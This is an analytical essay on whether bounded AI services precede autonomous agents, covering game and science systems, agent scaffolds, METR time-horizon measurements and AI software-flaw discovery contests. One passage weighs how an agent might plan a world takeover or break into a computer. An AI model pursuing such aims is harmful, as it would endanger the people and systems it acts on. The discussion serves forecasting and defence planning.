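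A system that works alone for a day on a programming job and then stops is still a service by Drexler's definition, however impressive it is. A more informative test is to give the same system a goal with no endpoint. Dai would expect it to continue about as competently as before, while on Drexler's 2019 account one would expect it to lack something essential.

Drexler predicted in 2023 that the leading general-purpose language systems would use several models, and wrote in AI Prospects in 2026 that compound systems had become dominant and that "agentic" workflows organised work on particular tasks. This is weaker evidence for his view than it seems, because Shah also expected compound systems to lead on the hardest tasks until integrated ones caught up. Distinguishing the two views would require checking whether compound systems keep their lead on a task as models improve, and whether their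 parts are specialised models or copies of one general model with different instructions. Drexler's 2023 forecast also narrowed the disagreement, because he expected the most versatile services to evolve into functional equivalents of aligned general agents.

If Gwern is right, people will check less of what AI systems do as the systems improve, starting where speed matters most. Drexler expected the same for tactical decisions but thought people would keep making the strategic ones, so one can test the two views by seeing whether companies and armies also stop reviewing strategy.

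The defence plan depends most on where good security tools come from. Defenders could use specialised systems that find flaws in software and do little else for years without bringing agents any closer. But if the tools come from general models that happen to have become good at programming, the same advance will also give attackers their tools and provide most of what anyone needs to build an agent.

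## Narrow superhuman systems that came before general agents

Whether defenders get specialised or general tools depends partly on which kind of system first becomes good at a hard task. People have been building machines that outperform every human at some task since at least the 1990s. For more than two decades all of these machines were narrow, but since about 2020 some have been more general.

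### Games

IBM's chess computer Deep Blue defeated the human world champion in 1997. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert et al., 2017) explains how such programs work. Human experts choose the features of a position that matter, such as how many pieces each side has and how safe the king is, and the program combines them into a score. It then searches a vast number of possible continuations for the one with the best score. Much of its skill comes from chess knowledge that people put in by hand, so adapting it to another problem takes a lot of work.

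This approach did not carry over to Go. According to *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on games and machine learning, nobody could find good rules of thumb for the game. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes DeepMind's AlphaGo, which instead learned to select moves with one kind of network and evaluate positions with another. AlphaGo won 99.8% of its games against other Go programs and beat the European champion 5–0, which people had thought was at least a decade away.

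AlphaZero, which DeepMind described in December 2017, learned chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess) by playing against itself, starting with only the rules, whereas AlphaGo had first learned from human games. In chess it overtook Stockfish, a world-champion program, after four hours of training on more than 5,000 specialised chips. It then played 100 games against Stockfish without losing any, while examining 80,000 positions a second compared with Stockfish's 70 million.

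*Learning to Play* credits AlphaZero as the first to show that a game program could be both general and strong. This is true of the method, but DeepMind trained a separate copy for each game, and the copy that learned chess could not play Go. This matters for the services-first premise because a laboratory building a narrow system may also be developing a method with much wider uses. For example, DeepMind later used AlphaZero's algorithm to prove theorems.

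Poker looked harder for a machine because players hide their cards and bluff. *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker* (Brown and Sandholm, 2019) presented Pluribus, a program for six-player Texas hold'em. Pluribus began by playing randomly against copies of itself. After each hand it calculated how much better or worse the other available actions would have turned out, and it gradually chose the better ones more often. During real games it searched for improvements to this strategy, but it did not try to adapt to its opponents' habits. Training took eight days on one server and would have cost about $144 in rented computing. Carnegie Mellon University, where Brown and Sandholm worked, reported that Pluribus came out ahead over 10,000 hands against 13 professionals, each of whom had won more than $1 million at poker.

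### Proteins and weather

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape, and finding that shape in a laboratory can take months or years. Scientists had been trying for more than 50 years to predict it from the amino acid sequence. Every two years they test their methods in a competition called CASP, using structures that laboratories have recently solved but not yet published. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans et al., 2021) describes the system that DeepMind entered in 2020, usually called AlphaFold 2. Its median error for the protein's backbone was 0.96 ångströms, less than the width of a carbon atom, while the next best method had an error of 2.8 ångströms.

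DeepMind trained AlphaFold 2 on a public archive in which biologists had collected the structures of around 100,000 different proteins. It then added the network's own most confident predictions, drawn from about 350,000 further sequences, to the training data. The designers also built knowledge of the subject into the network. For example, it processes pairs of amino acids in groups of three, because the distances between any three points in space constrain one another. The finished system can only take in a sequence, along with related sequences from other organisms, and return the positions of the atoms with an estimate of how reliable each part is.

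Weather forecasters traditionally use supercomputers to solve equations for the physics of the atmosphere. In December 2022, Lam, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues introduced *GraphCast*, a network that instead learned from 39 years of weather records to predict how conditions change over six hours. Feeding each prediction back into the network extends the forecast to ten days. The full forecast takes less than a minute on a single chip, compared with around an hour for the leading conventional forecast, from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts.

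GraphCast was significantly more accurate than that forecast on 90% of 1,380 measures, and most of the exceptions were in the stratosphere. It also predicted the paths of tropical cyclones better from 18 hours to almost five days ahead, without being trained specifically to do so. It has 36.7 million parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets), far fewer than a large language model. These results compare GraphCast with another computer program, because no human could produce such a forecast by hand.

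### Why narrow systems were enough

In each of these cases, a computer could score the result without human judgment. A game has a winner, a poker hand has a payout, and a forecast can be compared with the weather that followed. Developers could therefore make millions of small improvements automatically.

The narrow systems also had plenty of training data. The rules of a game are enough to simulate it perfectly, so AlphaZero and Pluribus could generate as many games as their computing time allowed. Systems for predicting protein structures and weather needed archives, which other people had spent decades assembling for their own purposes. A defender who wants a similar system for a task without an archive would have to build the archive first, which could take longer than training the system.

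None of the systems had to work out what its task was or act in an open world, where possible actions and events have no fixed limit. Even in poker, where opponents' cards are hidden, a player can only fold, call or bet.

In 2021 Ngo discussed what to conclude from such cases with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who has long warned about the dangers of advanced AI. Ngo began by observing that several "grand challenges" had been solved by systems far less general than people had expected. People had once considered chess the pinnacle of human reasoning, yet the program that mastered it was essentially useless for practical tasks. Go needed more flexible learning, but the programs that mastered it were still nowhere near generalising to anything else. Ngo thought the same of the video games StarCraft and Dota and of protein folding. He expected the trend to continue until after AI was superhuman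 at proving theorems, programming and many other white-collar jobs.

Yudkowsky could easily imagine an AI proving the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, before any catastrophe. He was much less willing to accept that an AI might safely get as far as designing microscopic machines that proteins could help build. He considered these different orders of problem, and thought that only solving the second could change the world's strategic situation.

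Ngo's observation gives the services-first premise some support. If people have repeatedly overestimated how much generality a hard task needs, they may be overestimating it for defence too. But researchers often chose games as challenges because games have clear rules and scores, so the list contains many tasks that suited narrow systems from the start. There were also hardly any capable general models before about 2020, so Deep Blue's arrival before general agents is weak evidence for the premise. Tasks on which both kinds of system have competed provide a better test.

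### The reversal in mathematics

Mathematics appears to suit narrow systems almost as well as Go does, because a program can check every step of a proof written in a formal language such as Lean. Specialised systems led at first. Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) describes how AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 together solved four of the six problems from that year's Olympiad, the most prestigious mathematics competition for school students. They scored 28 points, one short of a gold medal.

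AlphaProof combined a language model with AlphaZero's learning algorithm. It practised on millions of problems and trained on each proof that Lean accepted. AlphaGeometry 2 worked only on geometry and solved its problem in 19 seconds. But people first had to translate the problems into formal language, and the systems needed up to three days for some of them, while the students had nine hours for all six.

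General models overtook these systems within a year. *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* (Luong and Lockhart, 2025) reported in July 2025 that a version of Google's general model Gemini had solved five of the six new problems, for 35 points. The model read the questions as the organisers had written them and produced ordinary written proofs within the students' time limit. Several other AI models also solved five problems that month, and Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) dates the tipping point to that summer. AlphaProof's developers published their full method in Nature in November 2025 and, according to Nature Asia (2025), still described limits on the kinds of difficult problem it could solve.

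Google gave the winning version of Gemini extra training on mathematical reasoning, access to a collection of good solutions, and general hints about how to approach Olympiad problems, which makes it a less pure example of a general model. The need for such special treatment does not seem to have lasted. The mathematician Daniel Litt later told Epoch AI, a research group, that basically every leading model had reached gold on the latest Olympiad.

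In 2026 general models moved on to open problems. On August 1 OpenAI published ten results in mathematics and theoretical computer science from an internal version of its Astra model. The computing needed to find all ten would cost a customer about $2,000, according to a company estimate quoted in the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge. In September OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, about the equations of fluid flow. On November 20 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with the company's general model, Claude. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, describes the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, which independent mathematicians verified the next day with several checking programs.

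Both sides of the 2021 discussion had allowed for something like this, but the way it happened fits Ngo's trend poorly, because Claude also writes software and answers questions about almost anything. Anthropic reported that in earlier work on the same hypothesis, Claude failed to settle it but found other new results, wrote them up as a paper and worked with an employee on a Lean version. One model covered discovery, explanation and formal checking, which developers might once have assigned to three separate services.

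Specialised tools are still useful. Nobody could have confirmed 17 million lines in a day without a program that checks proofs. DeepMind has also continued to develop its formal systems, and a team there used a later one, AlphaProof Nexus, to settle nine open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. On this evidence, narrow programs may still be used to check answers after general models have taken over finding them.

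General models did best in mathematics, whereas a small specialised network could do best in weather forecasting. A likely reason is that mathematicians write in the same languages as everyone else, so a model trained on text has already learned a great deal of mathematics and can read a new question without having it translated. Very little of what people have written would help a network predict air pressure over the Atlantic from a grid of measurements, and narrow systems keep their lead where broad knowledge adds so little. A clear score and plenty of practice therefore seem to make superhuman performance come early, but they don't determine which kind of system achieves it.

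Translation and programming support this explanation, since both depend heavily on broad knowledge that people have written down. Translation was Drexler's leading example of a bounded service, and companies had run dedicated translation systems for years. But in 2024, general language models ranked at or near the top for most language pairs in the field's main annual competition. In programming, OpenAI reported in early 2025 that its general reasoning model o3 had outperformed a version of an earlier model that the company had specially prepared for the International Olympiad in Informatics. o3 did so without the strategies that people had designed for the earlier version to use in the contest.

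### Where the tasks of a defence plan fall

Yudkowsky asked Ngo which restricted set of questions would be enough to save the world and could be answered without dangerously general machinery. Drexler's plan also depends on an answer to this question. If the historical pattern holds, narrow systems should stay ahead longest in parts of vaccine design and in recognising familiar intrusions. General models should take the lead in finding software flaws and then in writing fixes, and strategic advice should be the last to reach a superhuman level.

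Vaccine designers need to know the shapes of proteins, and predicting those shapes is among the work that narrow systems already do best. AlphaFold 2 has been able to predict many of them since 2020. This is the best example in the record of a useful defensive capability that arrived years before anything like a unified autonomous agent. But a predicted shape doesn't show whether a vaccine will protect people. Researchers have to find that out in trials, which they can't simulate as accurately as a program can simulate a chess game from the rules. Better design tools could therefore arrive early and still leave defenders with a long build time.

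Detecting intrusions is a little like weather forecasting, because computer networks constantly produce measurements that their owners can store for years. But unlike the weather, an intruder can study a detector and change behaviour to avoid it. Pluribus dealt with clever opponents without adapting to them, but the rules of poker limited what those opponents could do. Narrow detectors should therefore do well against attacks that resemble past ones and much less well against new methods. Deciding whether a strange event is an attack can also require knowing what the organisation's staff were trying to do that day, which makes the task more open-ended.

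Finding software flaws has more in common with mathematics. Defenders can run their own copy of a program as often as they like, and a crash is as clear a signal as a lost game. Other flaws cause no crash. If a hospital's program shows a patient's records to the wrong doctor, it keeps running normally, and a reviewer can recognise the flaw only by understanding what the programmers intended. Programmers have also published a great deal of code and discussion, so a general model starts with much of the knowledge it needs. AI already does some of this work. *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026), by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, attributes most of the extra flaws disclosed that year in two widely used programs, cURL and OpenSSL, to reports that credit AI, but such reports explain little of the rise at Firefox or Microsoft.

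Writing fixes should follow closely because it draws on the same knowledge, though fixes are somewhat harder to score. A computer can confirm that an attack no longer works and that the program still passes its tests, but the tests may miss something users rely on, and the program's maintainers have to judge whether the change is acceptable.

Specialised systems kept their lead in the Olympiad for only a year, so defenders of software can't count on a long period in which they have superb flaw-finders and nobody has a capable general model. Agents could still take longer to arrive. In the mathematical cases, the general model was still delivering a service in Drexler's sense, because people set the problem and the work ended with a proof. Defenders could therefore have a useful interval before agents arrive, even if their tools are general, but its length would depend on the conversion lag.

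Strategic advice has almost none of the features that helped the early systems. Nobody can replay a treaty negotiation a million times, and the results of a defence policy may take years to appear and remain disputed afterwards. Ngo thought a similar obstacle would delay the agents that worried him most, those trained by trial and error on open-ended goals. Long-term feedback from the real world comes slowly, and he expected that artificial worlds rich enough to replace it would be hard to build. Yudkowsky replied that building suitably challenging environments would not be much of a bottleneck compared with making the AI more intelligent.

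Dai had found it plausible that strategic planning would arrive late, and if Ngo is right, slow feedback is one reason it would. But general models can learn a good deal about strategy from what people have written. The same kind of learning ended the lead of specialised systems in mathematics, and it could bring strategic planning sooner than the slow pace of real-world feedback would suggest.

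## How quickly a capable model becomes an agent

In 2019, Dai and Shah could only argue about the conversion lag, the time needed to turn a capable model into an agent. Since 2023, developers have turned several capable models into agents, so the lag can now be measured.

### The loop around the model

A language model by itself takes in text and returns text. It can't open a file or run a program, and it keeps nothing from one request to the next. To make it act, developers add a scaffold, which is ordinary software that gives the model tools and memory and runs it in a loop.

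Suppose a library's program calculates when books are due back, and one of its automatic tests fails. A programmer types in the goal of making the test pass without changing it. The scaffold sends the model this goal and a short description of the commands it can use to read files, edit them and run programs. The model proposes running the test, and the scaffold extracts the command from the reply, runs it and collects the result. A book borrowed on February 15, 2023 for fourteen days should be due on March 1, but the program gives February 29, a date that didn't exist that year.

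The scaffold adds the command and its result to the earlier text and sends everything back to the model. The model then requests the file that handles dates. On the next pass, it finds a line that treats every year as a leap year and proposes a correction, which the scaffold applies. The model requests another test run. The test passes, the model outputs a message that the task is finished, and the loop stops.

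The scaffold contributed very little to this repair. It contains nothing about calendars or finding mistakes in programs. Its memory is only a record of what has happened so far, which it resends on every pass, and its tools are the commands any programmer would use. It also contains a stopping rule, which usually ends the run when the model reports that it is done or has used up a fixed allowance of time or computing. A programmer could replace that rule in a minute with one that tells the model to look for more work.

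### Sixteen days and two years

OpenAI released GPT-4 on March 14, 2023. On March 30, 16 days later, Toran Bruce Richards, who ran a small video game company, published Auto-GPT, a program that let the model break a goal into smaller tasks, search the web, save files and prompt itself for the next step. Building it did not require a laboratory, and connecting a planner to an executor turned out not to be complicated, as Dai had suggested.

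But Auto-GPT was unreliable. It tended to repeat steps or lose track of what it was doing, and it seldom finished a substantial job. This was mostly due to the model. METR (2026) estimated that this version of GPT-4 had a 50% chance of completing software tasks that take a skilled person about three and a half minutes. A poor scaffold can't explain much of that result, because METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* says that before measuring a model, staff try it on a small set of tasks, choose a scaffold that suits it and fix failures unrelated to its ability.

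A small chance of error at each step adds up over a long job. An agent that gets each step right 95% of the time but can never recover from a mistake will finish a 50-step job about 8% of the time. At 99% per step, it will finish about 60% of the time. An agent that notices and repairs its mistakes can do much better than either figure. METR's paper *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* attributes the growth in what agents can do mainly to greater reliability and better adaptation to mistakes, together with better reasoning and tool use.

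How long it took to develop useful agents depends on what counts as useful. If the standard is a 50% success rate on tasks that take a professional an hour, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet met it in February 2025, almost two years after GPT-4. Claude Opus 4.5 reached the same success rate on tasks that take a professional about five hours that November.

Better scaffolds explain little of this improvement. SWE-bench tests whether a system can resolve real problems reported in public software projects. In July 2025 its developers released mini-SWE-agent, a scaffold of about 100 lines of Python. Running Claude Sonnet 4, it resolved 65% of the 500 problems in a human-checked version of the test. Anthropic had reported about 70% for the same model with its own unpublished scaffold. SWE-bench's developers had earlier spent more than a year on a more elaborate scaffold, begun when models were good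 at little besides conversation. The benchmark's default comparison now runs every model in mini-SWE-agent.

METR found similar evidence in January 2026, when it moved from its own evaluation software to the UK AI Security Institute's and ran five models on the same tasks in both. Two models did significantly worse after the move. The estimated length of task a model could handle changed by at most about a third in either direction. GPT-4o's estimate fell from 9.2 minutes to 6.0, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from 122 to 164. The choice of scaffold matters, but much less than the choice of model, since under either system the strongest of the five could handle tasks at least 30 times as long as the weakest could.

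Turning a capable model into a dependable agent has two parts, and only the first, writing the loop, is open to anyone with such a model. People wrote the loop for GPT-4 in days. Making a model dependable inside the loop took years, and laboratories did that by training other models. It is therefore a little misleading to say that GPT-4 took two years to become a dependable agent, because it never became one.

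Laboratories now train models to act as agents before releasing them. By 2025 they were training models specifically to write software as agents, and they had good commercial reasons to, much as Gwern had argued. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that some OpenAI researchers run up computing bills of as much as $23,000 a day on coding agents. Because the training is done before release, someone who gets a new model has only the quicker work left, such as connecting it to a scaffold and adjusting it. METR says that a full evaluation, which includes this work as well as carrying out more than a thousand runs and checking them for cheating, takes at least one to two weeks.

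The two-year wait gives Drexler's account some support. From 2023 people had a model that did useful work on request but was a poor agent, so useful services came before dependable agents. But his 2019 account attributed the delay to missing conceptual breakthroughs, and METR's data show fairly steady growth from 2019 onwards, which makes such a breakthrough hard to identify. One possible candidate is the reinforcement learning that developers began applying heavily to reasoning around 2024, when growth may have sped up, but even that took a couple of years to arrive rather than decades.

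Defenders also cannot expect the same delay again, because dependability carries over, at least in part, from one skill to another. GPT-4 could write code but could not work on its own for long. New models already can, so when one gets better at finding flaws in software, it can act on that skill immediately.

### What METR measures

METR measures a model's 50% time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes in half of its attempts. METR hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity and times them on the same tasks as the agents, generally with the same instructions and tools. A task's length is the geometric mean of the professionals' times on successful attempts. The set that METR introduced in January 2026 has 228 tasks, all of which a computer can score, and each agent attempts each task six times.

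METR then fits a curve to the results. If *t* is the time a person needs for a task and *h* is the model's horizon, the curve has this form:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β)

The number β sets how sharply the probability of success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the probability is one half for any β. METR also reports an 80% horizon, the task length at which the probability is 80%, which is always shorter than *h*. If β were 1, the 80% horizon would be a quarter of *h*.

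A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people about two hours. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster. Their chance of success also varies between tasks of similar length, so a two-hour horizon does not mean even odds on every two-hour task. When METR put GPT-5's horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes, the model always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

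The table below gives METR's estimates for some leading models. The figure for Opus 4.6 comes from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), whose author works at METR. The other figures date from January 2026 and are slightly out of date, because METR corrected a statistical mistake in its measurements that March.

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
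|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (first version) | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 to 106 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

Cotra guessed in January that the longest horizon at the end of 2026 would be about 24 hours, but by March thought this was much too low. By May, METR was warning that it could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours because too few of its tasks were that long. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's next update, was published on November 20, with longer tasks and some that call for judgment. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of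 Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing the news site The Information, puts the horizon of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at about a human work week and the doubling time at about 3.6 months. Going from three and a half minutes to 40 hours is an increase of nearly 700 times in under four years, although the two figures come from different sets of tasks.

The growth rate of METR's time horizons is more trustworthy than any single estimate of the horizon. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long people need for each task. The doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error as large as the differences between individual people would change the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The data are weakest for long tasks. In the January set, METR had timed people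 on only five of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and had estimated the rest.

Multiplying the time horizon by the same factor does not always take the same amount of progress either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks taking people 2 to 30 minutes were about equally hard for AI systems, but beyond 30 minutes, difficulty rose steadily with length. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours. GPT-4's horizon was near the bottom of the 2-to-30-minute range, so a modest improvement in the model would have raised it a great deal. The growth since early 2025 is harder to attribute to this effect.

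### From test tasks to real work

METR's tasks are also tidier than most work, because each is self-contained, has clear instructions and ends in a result that a computer can check. The people METR times have little background in the tasks, so a week-long task is one that would take a new contractor a week, and someone who knows the project might finish it much sooner. Agents do substantially worse when reviewers judge their work as a whole than when a program scores it. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the method to other fields, including self-driving and the use of ordinary computer programs. Horizons there have also grown exponentially, but from different levels, and METR expects them to differ by several orders of magnitude across all paid work.

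Udinmwen reports OpenAI figures showing that agents completed 46% of the company's own research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. They succeeded 79% of the time at checking on training runs but failed 75% of complex programming tasks on the software that runs finished models.

The technology writer Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, draws a harsher conclusion from OpenAI's data. Extrapolating METR's chart gave the leading models an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours on September 1. Naam calculates that this is 133 times the horizon OpenAI found in practice, which would be about 12 minutes. The ratio falls to 33 when Naam compares estimates for the same models.

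These figures are closer than they seem, because 80% is a demanding standard for untidy work. If agents succeed on 80% of 12-minute tasks and 46% of three-hour tasks, the 50% horizon on METR's curve is a little over two hours. Some failures may also be on tasks nobody could have done, an objection Naam discusses. Two hours is still far short of a work week. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found a similar shortfall when Epoch AI gave six models tasks from its own work. None of the models, including the two that lead Epoch's index of general capabilities, met the standard Epoch sets for employees.

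Agents are weakest where nobody can quickly check the answer. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that in METR's November tests, models had to design new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's staff found none of the evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Reinforcement learning is harder to apply to such work, which fits Ngo's expectation that slow feedback would hold back the agents that worried him most.

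### Services with longer and longer jobs

Drexler could reply that none of this counts against him, because a coding agent that stops when its job is done is still a service. In the abstract of his 2019 report, he describes agents as "a class of service-providing products", and in the report he argues that developers can train agents in human-like environments and still get useful, bounded services from them.

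The reply is correct about the definition, so the spread of coding agents does not show that unified autonomous agents have arrived. The defence plan depends on how much a coding agent would have to change to become one. It would have to persist after any single job, pursue a goal with no natural end, and work across many domains.

Making a model persistent is largely a matter of programming. A scaffold can save notes to a file and restart the model every morning. It is less clear whether the resulting agent would work reliably over long periods. An agent that completes week-long tasks half the time has almost no chance of completing fifty in a row. It would not need to if it could recognise a failure and try something else, but METR's tests end with the task, so they provide little evidence of how well agents would perform over a year.

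Open-ended goals are harder. Removing the rule for stopping is trivial, but an agent without a set task has to decide what is worth doing, and models did badly at that kind of judgment in November. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced in September that the company had built an automated "research intern" for well-defined research tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities, judge which ideas to pursue and decide whether to deploy the results. OpenAI hopes to have an automated researcher by March 2028, also under human supervision. In November 2025, the SWE-bench group released a separate test for models that work towards goals instead of set tasks, which suggests that researchers consider this a different ability.

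Current systems come closest to unified autonomous agents in their scope. General models already work across many fields, though not equally well, and OpenAI advertises that GPT-6 Astra can build a website or a game from a prompt and put it online.

By these tests, the agents of late 2026 are mostly services that do long jobs. But the scaffold and the instructions determine which task an agent does and when it stops, and anyone who runs the model can rewrite both. The only limit a user can't simply edit away is the model's poor judgment about open-ended work. That limit would seriously hamper a machine that had to plan a takeover of the world, because such a plan may give no clear sign for years of whether it is working. It would hamper an agent much less if its aim were narrow, such as breaking into a particular computer, because the agent would find out at once whether it had got in.

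## When AI became able to find and fix software flaws

Defenders get the same quick feedback as attackers when looking for flaws, because a crash immediately confirms that a flaw is real, but no test can fully confirm that a repair works.

Suppose a photo viewer reserves memory according to a size written in each file, but never checks that the size is right. A file with a false size could make the program overwrite memory it is using for something else. Finding this flaw means noticing the missing check. Proving it means producing a file that triggers the overwrite, since code elsewhere may already reject such files. Fixing it means adding the check everywhere it is needed without rejecting valid photos. A defender needs all three done, and AI systems became good at them at different times.

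### Automated testing before language models

Programmers automated much of the search for flaws decades ago. In the late 1980s Barton Miller, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, and his students fed random characters to common programs and crashed about a quarter of the programs. This technique, called fuzzing, has since become much more effective. A modern fuzzer keeps any input that reaches a new part of the program and makes further random changes to that input. Since 2016 Google has continuously run fuzzers on important open-source software, whose code anyone can read and reuse. By 2023 these fuzzers had helped developers fix more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in about 1,000 projects.

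When a fuzzer finds an input that crashes a program, that input proves the flaw exists. But a fuzzer tests only the code that somebody has connected it to, works poorly when inputs have to follow elaborate rules, and doesn't explain what went wrong. In a comparison reported by InfoQ (2026), the security researcher Thomas Ptacek said that crashes found by fuzzers can stay unresolved for months. He also said that static analysers, which look for suspicious patterns without running the program, produce large numbers of hypothetical flaws that people then have to sort through at great expense.

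DARPA, the research agency of the US military, tried to automate all three jobs in its Cyber Grand Challenge, which ended in Las Vegas in August 2016. Seven machines competed without human help. Each had to defend its own copies of a set of programs while attacking its rivals' copies, and it lost points if its repairs slowed or broke a program. The machines combined fuzzing with symbolic execution, which treats a program's input as an unknown and calculates what values would make the program reach a particular point. The winner, Mayhem, earned its makers $2 million.

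A bounded, fully automatic service could therefore find, prove and fix flaws several years before capable general models existed. However, the organisers had greatly simplified the task. *ATLANTIS* (2025), a paper by the team that won DARPA's next contest, describes the programs as simplified and running on a contrived computer architecture. Mayhem played against human teams later that week and came last.

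### General models start reading code

Language models could also read code and reason about what its programmers meant it to do. Big Sleep, a joint project of Google's security researchers and DeepMind, gave a model tools for browsing code, running small programs and examining a program as it ran. In October 2024 it found a serious memory flaw in SQLite, a database program built into most phones and web browsers. The developers fixed the flaw the same day, before it reached an official release. Google's researchers then ran a fuzzer on the same code for 150 hours of processor time and did not find the flaw.

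People had narrowed the search considerably by showing the model recent changes to SQLite and asking it to look for related problems that the changes had left behind. The model found one flaw, and people wrote the fix. The result showed that a general model could find a flaw that conventional testing had missed, but not that it could do so reliably.

Models soon needed less software around them to find flaws. In *How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899* (2025), Heelan described finding an unknown flaw in the Linux kernel by sending code to OpenAI's model o3, with no scaffold or tools. The kernel is the core of the Linux operating system, which runs most of the world's servers and, in a modified form, Android phones. According to InfoQ, by April 2026 the researcher Nicholas Carlini had used Claude Code, Anthropic's ordinary programming agent, to find five confirmed kernel flaws, including one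 that had been there for 23 years.

### The AI Cyber Challenge

These examples don't show how often the models failed. The best early measurements come from DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, which ran from 2023 to 2025 and used real open-source software. In *SoK*, Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) examined the contest using its official database and the finalists' code. Forty-two teams entered and seven reached the final, where their systems ran for about 143 hours. Each team had $85,000 to spend on computing and $50,000 on language models. Trail of Bits (2025), the security company that came second, says the rules prohibited human interaction.

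The organisers planted 63 flaws in the software. They wrote most by hand, modelling them on old flaws without copying them, so that the models could not have seen the answers in training. Some tasks covered a whole project and others only a recent change to one. A system earned one or two points for an input that demonstrated a flaw, and three to six for a patch that fixed the flaw and kept the program working. Late answers earned fewer points, and inaccurate submissions reduced the system's total.

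The table compares the final with the semifinal a year earlier. The figures come from DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) and from slides by the contest's manager, Carney, in *Announcing the Winners of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge*.

| | Semifinal, August 2024 | Final, August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Planted flaws found | 22 of 59 (37%) | 54 of 63 (86%) |
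| Planted flaws patched | 15 of 59 (25%) | 43 of 63 (68%) |
| Average time to submit a patch | 2 hours | 45 minutes |
| Real flaws found | 1 | 18 |

The totals combine the work of all seven systems, so a defender who had run only one of them might have done much worse. The systems also produced patches for 11 of the 18 real flaws. All 11 were in Java programs. The systems patched none of the six in programs written in C, the language of the Linux kernel. Zhang and colleagues later counted 25 real flaws and 12 patched, a share only somewhat lower.

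DARPA put the average cost at about $152 per task. Carney defines this as the cost of one successful submission of any kind, including a demonstration of a flaw or a correct judgment about somebody else's report, so it isn't the cost of repairing a flaw. The seven teams spent $359,000 in total and patched 43 planted flaws, or about $8,300 per flaw, though this overstates the cost because all the teams worked on the same flaws.

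The planted flaws were also easier to find than they appear from the headline figures. Zhang and colleagues ran a standard fuzzer on them under ideal conditions and found 34 of the 63. The finalists found 22 that the fuzzer had missed, which the researchers credit mainly to language models. The models could, for example, work out the format of a complicated file from the code that reads it, or see how a recent change had created a problem. But the finalists missed some flaws that the fuzzer caught, usually for mundane reasons such as running out of disk space. Two of the three leading systems stopped working partway through, and Team Atlanta won largely because its system kept going. Zhang and colleagues concluded that a system that reliably applied just the basic techniques would have finished in the top three.

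The contest also tested, in a small way, the disagreement between Drexler and Ngo about whether people should divide up the work or leave it to one capable system. Trail of Bits split the task into well-defined steps, used conventional tools wherever it could and avoided the most expensive models. Theori built its system to give the models as much autonomy as possible. It came third, and would have come second without the penalty for inaccurate submissions. The result doesn't clearly favour either design, because both systems broke down before the end.

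Every finalist relied on general models that any customer could rent, such as OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. The models accounted for only $82,000 of the spending, and most of the rest paid for ordinary computing. In August 2025 the best automatic defenders were still largely conventional testing systems that used general models for the parts that required understanding the code.

### From one contest to the Linux kernel

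The finalists then looked for flaws in software in real use. DARPA offered them a further $1.4 million for this work, and Cybersecurity Dive reports that by March 2026 they had found 83 flaws in more than 30 projects.

Other searches soon found far more. In June OpenAI and Trail of Bits began a programme called Patch the Planet, which used a version of GPT-5.5 adapted for security work. Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026) reports hundreds of bugs in the first week, along with 64 proposed code changes and 51 problem reports across 19 projects. The model could also set up conventional tools, and built a fuzzing laboratory in less than a day. The engineers estimated that this would have taken people at least several weeks. But OpenAI found that the models still raised many false alarms, so engineers reviewed every finding before it went to the software's maintainers.

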